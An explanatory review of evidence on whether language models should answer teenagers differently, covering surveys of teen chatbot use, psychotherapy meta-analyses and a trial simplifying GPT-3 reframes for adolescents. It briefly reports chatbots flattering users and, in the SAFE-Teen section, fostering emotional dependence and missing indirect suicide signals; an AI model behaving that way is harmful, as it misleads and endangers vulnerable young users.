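# Should language models answer minors differently? Evidence from digital self-help programmes

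## Digital self-help and the teenagers who use chatbots for it

A self-guided intervention is a structured mental health exercise that a person completes without a therapist. These exercises were originally workbooks and paper worksheets, and now include websites and phone apps, such as mood diaries, the meditation apps Headspace and Calm, and online copies of therapists' worksheets. Developers have begun to add language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Many adolescents (aged 13 to 17, unless a study defines them differently) skip the exercises and discuss their problems directly with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Researchers have found that some self-help programmes work less well for adolescents than for adults, which raises the question of whether a language model should answer minors differently.

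### Why people use self-help, and what it leaves out

Therapists are scarce and expensive. In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2024) name three groups self-help can serve: people with no access to a trained professional, people on waiting lists, and people in therapy who want something alongside it. An online exercise costs little to provide to each additional user and is available at night. People can also do it without anyone knowing, which spares them the stigma of asking for help.

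*Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, by the Jed Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity, gives further reasons why young people turn to AI. Those who had done so while struggling described more barriers to professional care than others did, including cost, unsupportive caregivers, and not knowing that help existed. Many found AI easier to talk to than people they knew and did not want to burden anyone.

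Self-help has no therapist to notice a misunderstanding, rephrase a question or spot danger. According to Sharma and colleagues, most self-guided programmes simply put the traditional worksheet online with few instructions, and people who work through one alone often find it mentally demanding and sometimes upsetting. A user who doesn't understand a sentence has nobody to ask, so the wording matters more than it would with a therapist.

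Findings about structured self-guided exercises apply only partly to open-ended chat with a tool like ChatGPT. A self-guided exercise has a fixed order of steps and an end, but a conversation with a general chatbot can go wherever the user takes it, and the reply may be advice, comfort, information or a question. Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), clinicians who treat adolescents, point out in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* that researchers have studied a small number of purpose-built therapeutic chatbots under controlled conditions, while most teenagers use general tools that nobody designed or validated for mental health. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* supports this with a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Of the 12% who had used generative AI for their mental health, 69% had used tools made for something else.

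### Cognitive restructuring, step by step

Cognitive restructuring, the most relevant exercise here, involves spotting a distorted negative thought and writing a more balanced one. It is central to cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on the link between what people think and how they feel. Sharma and colleagues describe it as a proven treatment strategy, especially for anxiety and depression. However, it may not work as well on a web page as it does with a therapist in the room.

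In one example, a PhD student whose research project has gone badly starts by writing down the troubling thought, "I'll never complete my PhD." A language model can add little at this point, but the program can ask what happened and how the student feels, and the model can use the answers in its later suggestions.

Next the student looks for thinking traps, which are biased or irrational patterns of thought. The student's thought assumes the worst outcome (catastrophising) and treats a guess about the future as knowledge (fortune telling). Other common traps are mind reading, where a person assumes what others think, and all-or-nothing thinking. Most people have never learned these categories, so a model can help a good deal by suggesting which traps a thought may contain. The user then has to recognise a pattern rather than recall one from a list.

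Finally, the student writes a reframe, a more balanced thought to replace the negative one. In the example, the student admits to imagining the worst case, accepts that this project failed, and adds that it produced hypotheses worth testing in the next one. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that people prefer empathic or specific reframes to overly positive ones. A model can draft several candidates, and the user can choose one, edit it, or ask for another that is more practical or more personal. However, a user who accepts the first draft doesn't practise writing a reframe.

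In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas describes being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. His fear resembles the PhD student's. In cognitive restructuring, he would have identified his prediction as fortune telling and written a more accurate thought, whereas a chatbot can just reassure him each time he asks.

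### How researchers measure whether a programme works

People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do. In a before-and-after comparison, that recovery looks like an effect of the programme. In a randomised trial, participants are randomly assigned to the programme or to an alternative, such as a waiting list or another version of the programme. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them beyond what chance would produce is due to the programme and is called the treatment effect.

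Trials measure distress on different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size. Hedges g is one such measure. It divides the difference between the two group averages by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread within the groups:

g = J × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With 40 people it shrinks the result by 2%, and in a large trial it hardly matters. Suppose people on a waiting list end with an average distress score of 25, people in the programme end with 22, and the standard deviation is 10. Then g is about 0.3 in the programme's favour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the programme does better than about 62% of those on the waiting list. With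 a programme that had no effect, the figure would be 50%. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A small effect can still be worth having when the programme is free and reaches many people.

A subgroup is a set of participants who share a characteristic, such as being under 18. An outcome gap, which is a difference in how two subgroups fare after a programme, is easy to confuse with a difference in how much the programme helped them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that distress falls by 6 points among adults who use a programme and by 4 points among adolescents who use it. If distress among people on the waiting lists falls by 2 points for adults and not at all for adolescents, the programme made a difference of 4 points in both groups. A researcher who saw only the people using the programme would wrongly conclude that it works less well for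 adolescents.

Researchers use an interaction test to check whether the treatment effect itself differs between two groups. When a trial splits into two equal halves, the estimated difference between their effects has twice the statistical uncertainty of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many participants. Most trials recruit only enough people to detect the overall effect, so when a trial shows no difference between adolescents and adults, it may have been too small to detect one. The opposite mistake, seeing a difference that isn't real, is also common. A researcher who checks twenty subgroups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one apparent difference by chance.

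### How many teenagers bring their feelings to a chatbot

Most American adolescents now use chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, found that 64% of those aged 13 to 17 did. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a census by the child-safety group Common Sense Media, found that by March 2026, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used one. The group's separate census of young people's media habits, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 77% of teenagers had used chatbots or AI companions in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly.

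Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for their mental health vary much more. The best-known figure, nearly one in five, comes from a survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues, which RAND announced in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The Jed Foundation (2026) published a far higher figure from schools enrolled in its own programmes, which are not a national sample.

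| Survey | Date | Respondents | Use in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND | Nov 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21 | Chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | AI for discussing feelings or personal problems | 39% of AI users aged 13–15; 48% of those aged 16–17 |
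| The Jed Foundation | Oct 2025–April 2026 | Over 5,500 middle and high school students | AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. A teenager might not count talking about a quarrel with a friend as "emotional support", whereas using AI "when stressed" could include a student who feels overwhelmed and asks for help putting tasks in order. The surveys also use different denominators. The Common Sense Media shares cover only adolescents who use AI, about nine in ten, so they come to roughly 35% of all 13- to 15-year-olds and 44% of all 16- and 17-year-olds.

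The one-in-five figure covers people up to the age of 21. Use was more common among 18- to 21-year-olds than among 12- to 17-year-olds, so the share for the younger group must be lower. The overall figure rose from 13.1% in an earlier survey. RAND describes the interval as a year, but PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* dates the earlier fieldwork to February and March 2025, only about nine months before the later survey. The two surveys also recruited through different panels, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

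At least one in eight American adolescents has probably sought emotional support from a chatbot, and a third or more have probably discussed something personal with an AI. Few prefer chatbots to people. In the Common Sense Media census, 56% of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would talk first to a trusted adult about their feelings, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

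In the RAND survey, 63% of those who had sought such advice had told nobody about it, and 92% called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that the 92% figure may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users more than the quality of the advice.

In the Jed Foundation data, the students who turned to AI for support were lonelier, had poorer mental health and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Kayla Anderson, who led that research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to distress or distressed students seek out AI. In either case, chatbot designers can expect the adolescents who raise their feelings with a chatbot to be worse off, on average, than their classmates.

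### How a chatbot learns a user's age, and three separate questions

A text chatbot cannot see who is typing. It can pick up a user's age from the conversation, or the company that runs it can supply the age in a system prompt. A system prompt is text that the company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model processes it along with the user's messages. It can set a tone, forbid a subject or state a fact, such as that the user is 14.

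Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested a system prompt written for teenage users. They ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a language model that played a teenager, with and without the prompt, and scored the replies against safety criteria they had developed with clinicians. The prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but even with the prompt, chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where they arose. The prompt stated the user's age and also told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, so the comparison cannot show how much the age alone contributed, or whether the same instructions would have protected a user of unknown age just as well.

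Commercial products combine even more components. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Whether to answer minors differently is three questions, and a company that releases a package like this decides all three at once.

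One is about easier wording. The PhD student's reframe could use shorter words and still give a 13-year-old the whole thought. Plenty of adults might prefer that version too, and a chatbot can offer it to anyone who asks, without knowing their age.

Changing the content of an answer, rather than just its phrasing, affects what a minor can find out or do. For example, a model might decline to discuss a drug, or send the minor to a parent instead. This may prevent serious harm, but it may also withhold an answer from someone with nobody else to ask, and gentler phrasing does not make up for that.

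A company needs to know a user's age only if it has decided that the wording or content should depend on it. Finding out affects everyone who uses the service, because the company cannot identify the minors without also judging the ages of the adults.

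## Whether adolescents do worse than adults in self-help

The outcome gap between adults and adolescents who use the same programme is the sum of two parts:

outcome gap = (treatment effect in adults − treatment effect in adolescents) + (adults' result without the programme − adolescents' result without it)

In the invented example in the previous section, the first part is zero and the second is 2 points, so the whole gap comes from what would have happened anyway.

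If adolescents improve less than adults in a self-help programme, the reason matters to anyone thinking of rewording it for them. A smaller treatment effect suggests that the programme suits adolescents badly, which its developers may be able to fix. But if adolescents would have recovered more slowly even without the programme, the cause may lie in their families, their schools or the problems they want help with, and the gap is no reason to suspect the wording.

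### Ratings by age on a mental health website

Sharma and colleagues offered their cognitive restructuring tool, which uses a language model to make suggestions, to visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US charity. Of the 43,347 people aged 13 and over who agreed to take part, 15,531 completed the final survey. Participants rated the strength of their emotion from 1 to 10 before and after the exercise. They also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they believed their reframe (relatability), that it had helped with the troubling thought (helpfulness), that they would remember it (memorability), and that they had learned how to deal with future negative thoughts (learnability).

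The 15,531 participants took part in several experiments that ran at the same time. They did not have to give their age, and the comparison by age covers only 941 people, 295 of them adolescents.

| Age | People | Fall in emotional intensity | Relatability | Helpfulness | Memorability | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 146 | 1.84 | 3.64 | 2.94 | 3.03 | 2.99 |
| 15–17 | 149 | 1.64 | 3.50 | 2.68 | 3.07 | 2.83 |
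| 18–24 | 247 | 1.98 | 3.78 | 3.13 | 3.48 | 3.15 |
| 25–34 | 179 | 2.00 | 3.89 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| 35–44 | 109 | 2.15 | 3.97 | 3.40 | 3.69 | 3.51 |
| 45–54 | 71 | 1.64 | 3.96 | 3.32 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| 55–64 | 32 | 1.88 | 3.96 | 3.46 | 3.96 | 3.21 |
| 65 and over | 8 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 3.88 | 4.13 |
| Overall mean | | 1.89 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 3.42 | 3.23 |

Under-18s' average scores were significantly below the overall mean on all four ratings. Sharma and colleagues report an average helpfulness rating of 2.87 for this group in the text, but weighting the table's two adolescent age bands by size gives 2.81. The other three pooled figures match the table to within 0.03, so 2.87 is probably an error. Using 2.81 slightly widens the gap in helpfulness between under-18s and the overall mean.

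The adults in the table gave the reframe an average helpfulness rating of 3.27, which is 0.46 of a point higher than the adolescents' average. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large in samples of this size. The two groups' ratings still overlap heavily. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average adolescent would have found the reframe more helpful than about 37% of adults did.

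Adolescents' emotions eased by 1.74 points on average, almost as much as adults' (1.96 points). Sharma and colleagues did not report this difference as significant, and the average fall was the same for people aged 45 to 54 as for those aged 15 to 17. Emotion is the only one of the five outcomes that participants rated both before and after the exercise.

The ratings also show no sharp change at 18. People aged 18 to 24 also rated helpfulness below the overall mean, and ratings keep rising into the late thirties. Age differences also appear in studies without teenagers. Saunders, Buckman and colleagues (2021) reported in *Older adults respond better to psychological therapy than working-age adults* that older people attending mental health services did better than younger adults. In a digital programme for employees, described in *Evidence-Based Mental Health at Scale* (2025), adults under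 50 improved more slowly than those over 65.

Sharma and colleagues compared 41 groups, defined by age, gender, ethnicity, education and type of problem, on five outcomes each, so about ten of the 205 comparisons would look significant at the 5% threshold by chance. The adolescents' lower scores for helpfulness, memorability and learnability passed a much stricter threshold of 0.1%, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the relatability result is less certain.

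A more serious limitation is that everyone in the study used some version of the tool. *Is There a Place for Cognitive Restructuring in Brief, Self-Guided Interventions?*, a later trial in schools, points out that this design cannot show whether cognitive restructuring works better than doing something else. The design also cannot show whether restructuring works better for adults than for adolescents. A waiting list would not have solved the problem for the four ratings, because people on it would have had no reframe to rate. The study would have needed a different exercise for adolescents and adults to rate in the same way.

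### Psychotherapy trials with a comparison group

Trials of psychotherapy do have comparison groups. *Psychotherapy for Depression Across Different Age Groups* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 366 randomised trials with 36,702 patients. The average effect on depression was g = 0.55 in adolescents and 0.77 in middle-aged adults (defined as 24 to 55). The effect was smallest in children aged 13 and under, at 0.35, and largest in young adults, at 0.98.

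These are treatment effects, so they come closer to the question than the website ratings do. They point the same way, but the difference between adolescents and middle-aged adults only just reached significance. It also depends on what the patients in the comparison group received:

| Comparison group | Effect in adolescents | Effect in middle-aged adults |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 0.78 | 0.96 |
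| Usual care | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Other, such as a placebo pill or a discussion group | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Cuijpers and colleagues found no significant differences by age when they compared therapy with waiting lists. They note that a waiting list is arguably the only comparison that is the same at every age. Usual care varies widely, and a 15-year-old may get more of it than a 40-year-old, for example from a school counsellor. Therapy would then add less for the 15-year-old even if it worked equally well.

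When Cuijpers and colleagues kept only the trials at lowest risk of bias (those with sound randomisation and proper handling of missing data, among other things), the age differences were no longer significant. The gap for adolescents also lost significance when they adjusted for other features of the trials, such as how patients were recruited and the country. Only 28 of the 453 comparisons involved adolescents, so these analyses had little power to detect a real gap. They conclude that effects are smaller in children and "probably also smaller in adolescents".

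The meta-analysis left out self-guided programmes with no professional support, so it covers face-to-face therapy and guided self-help but not the kind of exercise that visitors to Mental Health America completed alone.

### Digital programmes for young people

Meta-analyses of digital programmes disagree on whether adolescents do worse than adults. An early review, *The effectiveness of self help technologies for emotional problems in adolescents* (2008), compared its results with those of earlier reviews in adults. Adolescents gained about as much as adults did in two of those reviews, where average effects were around 0.4, but less than adults did in several others, where the averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Whether adolescents seem to do worse therefore depends largely on which adult review they are compared with.

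*Internet and Computer-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety and Depression in Youth* (Ebert, Zarski and colleagues, 2015) found an average effect size of 0.72 across 13 trials with 796 participants. Trials of adolescents had an effect size of 0.95, the highest of any age group and slightly above the 0.88 that an earlier meta-analysis found for computer-based programmes for adults.

The figure of 0.95 is a poor guide to teenagers, because Ebert and colleagues counted a trial as adolescent if all its participants were over 13 and no older than 25. Three of the six adolescent trials accepted people over 18. The largest, a Dutch trial of 16- to 25-year-olds averaging about 21, supplied 244 of the roughly 390 participants. When the team dropped every trial that included adults, the effect for all young people fell to 0.61. Eleven of the 13 programmes also included some guidance from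 a professional.

A later and larger analysis, *Internet-Delivered Interventions for Depression and Anxiety Symptoms in Children and Young People* (Eilert, Wogan and colleagues, 2022), had less favourable results. It pooled 16 randomised trials with nearly 2,000 participants, whose average age in each trial was 18 or below. It found effects of 0.25 on anxiety and 0.27 on depression, but the depression results varied so much between trials that the true effect could be zero.

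For adults, Kolaas, Berman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 57 trials in *Internet-delivered transdiagnostic psychological treatments for individuals with depression, anxiety or both*. Compared with waiting lists and similar passive conditions, the programmes had effects of 0.52 on depression and 0.45 on anxiety, about twice what Eilert and colleagues found in young people. Compared with groups that received some attention or an activity, the effects were 0.30 and 0.21, almost identical to those in young people. Eilert and colleagues pooled trials with both kinds of comparison, and the programmes and measures also differed between the two reviews, so comparing their averages cannot show whether age makes a difference. Only two of the 57 trials that Kolaas and colleagues reviewed were of adolescents, and their results were mixed.

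### Recent trials in adolescents

The school trial mentioned above is closest in content to the website study. The researchers gave each of 597 pupils aged 11 to 13, in two Massachusetts school districts, one of two 30-minute online programmes. Project Think taught cognitive restructuring. Pupils read how an older student questioned a thought such as "Nobody likes me", step by step, and then worked on an unhelpful thought of their own. Project Share encouraged pupils to talk about their feelings with people they trust.

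Symptoms of anxiety and depression fell in both the Project Think and Project Share groups over seven months, with no significant difference between them. The same was true of the 98 pupils who had started with the worst symptoms. Among those 98, the Project Think pupils were using cognitive restructuring more than the Project Share pupils at the end, but only because the Project Share pupils had come to use it less.

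One reading is that cognitive restructuring is too hard for this age group to learn alone in half an hour. It requires people to examine their own thoughts, and clinicians find it hard to teach young people even over several sessions. Project Think also gave no feedback on what pupils wrote, whereas a language model could have. But Project Share may itself have helped. Some pupils would also have improved without either programme, and the trial had no untreated group from which to estimate how many.

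Other programmes have done better against an active comparison. Researchers at Australia's Black Dog Institute randomised 665 adolescents aged 12 to 17 with mild to moderate depression to six weeks of the institute's app ClearlyMe alone, the app with weekly text-message support, or a series of information leaflets sent by text. They analysed 569, after removing fraudulent or duplicate responses, technical errors and people who withdrew. ClearlyMe teaches cognitive restructuring alongside relaxation, mindfulness and activity planning. With or without the support, it reduced depressive symptoms by about a third of a standard deviation compared with the leaflets, but the difference had gone by four months.

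Barry, Boomer and colleagues (2026) report a more lasting effect in *A Digital Behavioral Health Game for Adolescent Mental Health*. They followed 532 students aged 16 to 19 in Connecticut for a year. Half spent about five hours over six weeks playing a game designed to improve mental health, which Dartmouth News' *Video Games Built for Prevention Can Reduce Teen Depression* (2026) identifies as PlaySmart. The others played commercial games with no therapeutic content. After 12 months, the PlaySmart group scored 1.12 points lower on a 24-point depression scale, but the game had no detectable effect on anxiety. Depression was a secondary outcome and the difference was modest, but it was still present months after the students stopped playing.

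Two further reports fit this pattern. *A self-guided mobile app for symptoms of depression in adolescents* (Furman, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found that an app based on behavioural activation, which gets people to do more of what is rewarding or important to them, reduced symptoms. The app's maker was involved in the study. Scimex's *Gamified mental health interventions could help kids with depression and ADHD* summarises a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which game-based programmes helped with depression but not anxiety.

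These trials show that some self-guided programmes help adolescents, at least with depression. None of them enrolled a comparable group of adults, so they provide little evidence on whether adolescents do worse than adults.

### Programmes that leave some teenagers worse off

A programme can have a small average benefit and still harm some people. In the website study, 7.8% of participants of all ages felt worse after the exercise, most by one point out of ten. The study had no untreated group, so we can't tell how many would have felt worse anyway. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021) found that, in trials with depressed young people, 6% of those in therapy got clearly worse, compared with 13% in the control groups. In the ClearlyMe trial, 20.5% of adolescents who received leaflets reported suicidal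 thoughts at some point after the start, about twice the share among those who used the app.

Two school programmes had worse results. In MYRIAD, a large British trial, teachers gave mindfulness lessons to whole classes. On average, pupils did no better than those who had ordinary lessons, and pupils already at higher risk of mental health problems did slightly worse. In Australia, teenagers who took the WISE Teens classes on handling strong emotions reported more anxiety and depression afterwards than those who did not.

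Both programmes taught whole classes, including many pupils who had no particular problem and had not asked for help, so the results may not apply to someone who looks up a self-help exercise on a mental health website. Even so, they count against assuming that a psychological technique with good evidence in adults can't harm teenagers. Project Think also taught whole classes, and pupils' symptoms fell.

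### Possible reasons for the lower ratings

Sharma and colleagues suspected that the language model's suggestions were too hard to read. Participants aged 13 to 17 wrote the simplest thoughts and reframes of any age group, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. People with only a middle-school education also gave low ratings, averaging 2.89 for helpfulness. But age and education are hard to separate in this sample, because they rise together (correlation 0.62) and a 13-year-old cannot have finished high school.

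Adolescents aged 13 and 14 found the reframes more helpful than those aged 15 to 17 did, although a difference of that size could be chance. If difficult wording were the only problem, the youngest readers should have struggled most. The randomised comparison, in which simpler suggestions raised adolescents' ratings, is better evidence on wording.

The kind of problem people brought also affected their ratings. Work (3.54) and parenting (3.69) had some of the highest average helpfulness ratings, and few teenagers have a job or a child to worry about. Loneliness (2.74) and hopelessness (2.66) had some of the lowest. Some participants complained that the suggestions were superficial when a problem was complicated.

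However, this explains only a small part of the gap. Excluding thoughts about work and parenting lowers average helpfulness from 3.18 to 3.12, still well above the adolescents' 2.81. Thoughts about school and friendship both averaged 3.20, close to the overall average. Even if every participant aged 15 to 17 had written about loneliness, the average for that topic would predict a score slightly above the 2.68 they gave.

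Motivation is a more plausible obstacle, particularly in programmes that last for weeks. Adolescents who used ClearlyMe without support completed about two of its nine sections on average, and 44% completed none. Weekly text messages got more adolescents to start but did not improve their symptoms further. Adults also drop out of digital programmes. *A systematic review of digital and face-to-face cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* (Kambeitz-Ilankovic, Rzayeva and colleagues, 2022) covered studies in which the average age was about 40. Some 27% of participants dropped out, and programmes with human guidance reduced depression more than those without.

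On the Mental Health America site, 64% of those who agreed to take part left before the final survey. Only those who stayed gave ratings, so dropout could have distorted the comparison between adolescents and adults. The table would overstate how much worse adolescents' experience was if dissatisfied adults were more likely to leave than dissatisfied adolescents, and understate it if the reverse were true.

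Teenagers may also rate exercises more harshly than adults do. Trials with comparison groups show that helpfulness ratings can be only loosely related to benefit. In the ClearlyMe trial, adolescents who used the app on their own rated it 3.61 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those given leaflets rated them 3.64, although the app helped more with depression. A harsher standard would explain why adolescents on the website gave low ratings even though their emotions eased nearly as much as adults' did.

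Strong feelings could produce a similar pattern. Participants of any age who rated their initial emotion above 7 out of 10 had larger falls in intensity than other participants (2.13 points against 0.95) but rated their reframes as less helpful (3.09 against 3.49). Their higher starting scores left more room for a fall, and they may have found it harder to think of a convincing alternative while upset. Comparing adolescents with adults who started out equally upset would show how much initial intensity contributes to the difference between the age groups.

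Trials of therapy may also show smaller effects in young people because many of them improve without it. In the 2021 meta-analysis, 54% of those in therapy improved by a clinically meaningful amount, but so did 32% of those in the control groups. Improvement in a control group leaves a programme less room to show an effect. Cuijpers and colleagues suggest other reasons in their 2020 paper: most therapies for the young are adapted from therapies written for adults, and a depressed teenager, unlike an adult, usually cannot leave a household that makes the depression worse.

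### How far the claim holds

No study has shown that self-guided digital programmes have a smaller treatment effect in adolescents than in adults. The meta-analyses conflict, and most of the apparent differences come from comparing separate sets of trials that used different programmes, questionnaires and control groups. Adolescents probably benefit somewhat less than adults from psychotherapy for depression, although that difference is absent or uncertain in the most careful comparisons. Adolescents also rated one language-model tool as less helpful than adults did, by about a third of a standard deviation.

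Adolescents often fare worse than adults on some outcomes, but it is unproven that the programmes themselves help them less. The evidence is weakest that being under 18 is itself the problem, since ratings on the website rose gradually with age and were also below average among those aged 18 to 24.

A trial could test this directly by randomising adolescents and adults to the same programme or the same alternative exercise, then checking whether the programme's effect differed by age group (an interaction test). The 2020 meta-analysis found a gap in effect of 0.22 between adolescents and middle-aged adults. If that were the true difference, about 2,600 people would need to complete the trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is large for a psychotherapy trial, but the Mental Health America site supplied almost six times as many people.

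## The trial that simplified a language model's suggestions

Sharma and colleagues suspected that the suggested reframes were too hard for adolescents to read, so they had the language model reword them and gave the reworded versions to a random half of participants. Random assignment makes the experiment a fair test of whether the wording mattered, but not of whether the tool works.

The tool collected people's ages only at the end, in an optional survey, so it had no age information when it reworded suggestions for adults and adolescents.

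### Where the original wording came from

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote the suggestions. For each new thought, the program looked up the five most similar examples in a collection from mental health experts. Each example had a situation, a negative thought and a reframe. The program placed these examples before the new thought, and GPT-3 continued the pattern by writing a reframe. Participants saw three suggestions by default.

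A model that imitates experts' examples will probably also copy their vocabulary, which may not suit adolescents, who wrote more simply than the other age groups.

Sharma and colleagues measured the complexity of people's writing with the Coleman–Liau index, which Meri Coleman and Ta Lin Liau published in 1975. Many readability formulas count syllables, but this one counts letters, which a computer can do more reliably:

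index = 0.0588 × L − 0.296 × S − 15.8

L is the number of letters per 100 words and S is the number of sentences per 100 words. The result corresponds roughly to a US school grade. Longer words raise the grade, and so do longer sentences, because they reduce S.

One of the tool's suggestions, for a person who felt worthless, had 38 words, 154 letters and two sentences. That makes L (letters per 100 words) about 405.3 and S (sentences per 100 words) about 5.26, so the index is 23.83 − 1.56 − 15.8, or about 6.5. By this measure, a child midway through sixth grade, aged 11 or 12, could read it.

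The index is crude for a text this short. Replacing "accomplished" with "done" would lower the score by 1.2 grades. It is also a poor measure of what the writer can read. An adult who types "I'm worthless" scores 1.7, and Sharma and colleagues found that the thoughts people wrote averaged roughly grade 4 or below at every age. Adolescents wrote the simplest thoughts, but this is therefore weak evidence that they struggled to read the suggestions.

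### Rewriting for a fifth grader

The instruction to GPT-3 was to make each suggestion "easy to understand for a 5th grader", a child of 10 or 11, and also more casual. The suggestion for the person who felt worthless changed as follows:

| Original | Reworded |
|---|---|
| "I may not have achieved all of my goals yet" | "I haven't reached all my goals yet, but that's okay!" |
| "I'm still valuable and capable of doing great things" | "I'm still awesome and can do awesome things" |
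| "the things I have accomplished" | "the stuff I've already done" |
| "the potential I have to achieve even more" | "how much more I can do in the future" |

Sharma and colleagues published three such pairs. Applying the index to all three gives these scores:

| Thought | Words before | Words after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being worthless | 38 | 37 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Being alone for life | 28 | 52 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
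| Failing at school | 35 | 50 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

The rewording lowered each suggestion's index by two to four grades, although the one about loneliness still ended well above fifth grade. Two of the three suggestions also became much longer. American 13-year-olds are usually in seventh or eighth grade, so they should already have been able to read two of the three originals. Three examples can't represent the 46,593 suggestions participants saw across the study, but they raise the possibility that something other than reading difficulty was putting adolescents off.

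### What adolescents and adults reported

The rewording raised adolescents' ratings on three of the comparisons:

| Age | People | Rating | Original | Reworded | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 148 | Helpfulness | 2.77 | 3.17 | 0.40 | 0.0049 |
| 13–14 | 148 | Relatability | 3.72 | 4.04 | 0.32 | 0.0161 |
| 15–17 | 174 | Helpfulness | 2.76 | 3.19 | 0.43 | 0.0042 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. Neither adolescent group showed a significant change in emotional intensity, memorability or learnability, and relatability did not change significantly among those aged 15 to 17. The 760 adults showed no significant change on any of the five outcomes. Some adults said they would have preferred less casual language.

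Sharma and colleagues report the gains in helpfulness as 14.44% and 15.58%, but these percentages depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the scale had run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same gain among 13- and 14-year-olds would have been 23%. It is better to compare the gains with the standard deviation of helpfulness ratings across the study's participants, which was 1.35 points. The gains are about 0.3 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual convention.

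Five outcomes in three age groups make 15 comparisons. The strictest common correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by 15, which gives 0.0033, and none of the three results is significant at that level. However, two separate groups of adolescents gained almost exactly the same amount on the same rating, which would rarely happen by chance. Adolescents were also the reason for running the experiment, so the researchers didn't find this subgroup by searching the results.

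### How much of the gap closed

The mean helpfulness rating across the study's participants was 3.19. Participants aged 13 and 14 rated the original suggestions 0.42 below that mean and the reworded ones 0.02 below, so the rewording closed 95% of the gap. Those aged 15 to 17 rated the original suggestions 0.43 below the mean and the reworded ones level with it.

That benchmark includes the adolescents' own low ratings, so it is easier to reach than the adults' average of 3.27 in the comparison by age. Measured against the adults' average, the rewording narrowed the gap for all adolescents from about 0.51 to 0.09, or by roughly four-fifths. This calculation still assumes that adults' ratings would stay the same if everyone received the new wording.

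Adolescents had also rated memorability and learnability about a third of a point below the mean. The experiment did not show that rewording improved either, but it may have been too small to detect an improvement. Even if rewording had closed those gaps completely, each adolescent group would have had only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result.

### Whether adolescents gained more than adults

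It is tempting to conclude from a significant gain in adolescents and none in adults that simpler wording helps only the young. But "not significant" covers everything from no effect to an effect just short of the threshold. The adolescents' own results show the problem. Relatability rose significantly at 13 to 14 but not at 15 to 17, and few people would infer that a 14-year-old and a 15-year-old need different wording. An interaction test compares the two gains directly:

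z = (gain in adolescents − gain in adults) / √(SE² in adolescents + SE² in adults)

SE is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts an estimate. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Sharma and colleagues did not report this test, but their other figures are enough to calculate a rough version.

The standard errors for adolescents follow from the p-values. In a group of 148, a gain of 0.40 with a p-value of 0.0049 is about 2.86 times its standard error, so the standard error was 0.40 / 2.86, or 0.14. The same method gives 0.15 for those aged 15 to 17. Combining the two groups gives an average gain of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.10.

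The text gives no averages for adults, only the finding that no difference was significant. That still limits how large the effect on adults can have been. If adults' ratings varied as much as adolescents' did, judging by the adolescents' p-values, the standard error for 760 adults was about 0.07, so a change of more than 0.13 in either direction would have been significant. If the observed change was zero, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.13 to 0.13. If the change was just short of significance, the interval reaches 0.26.

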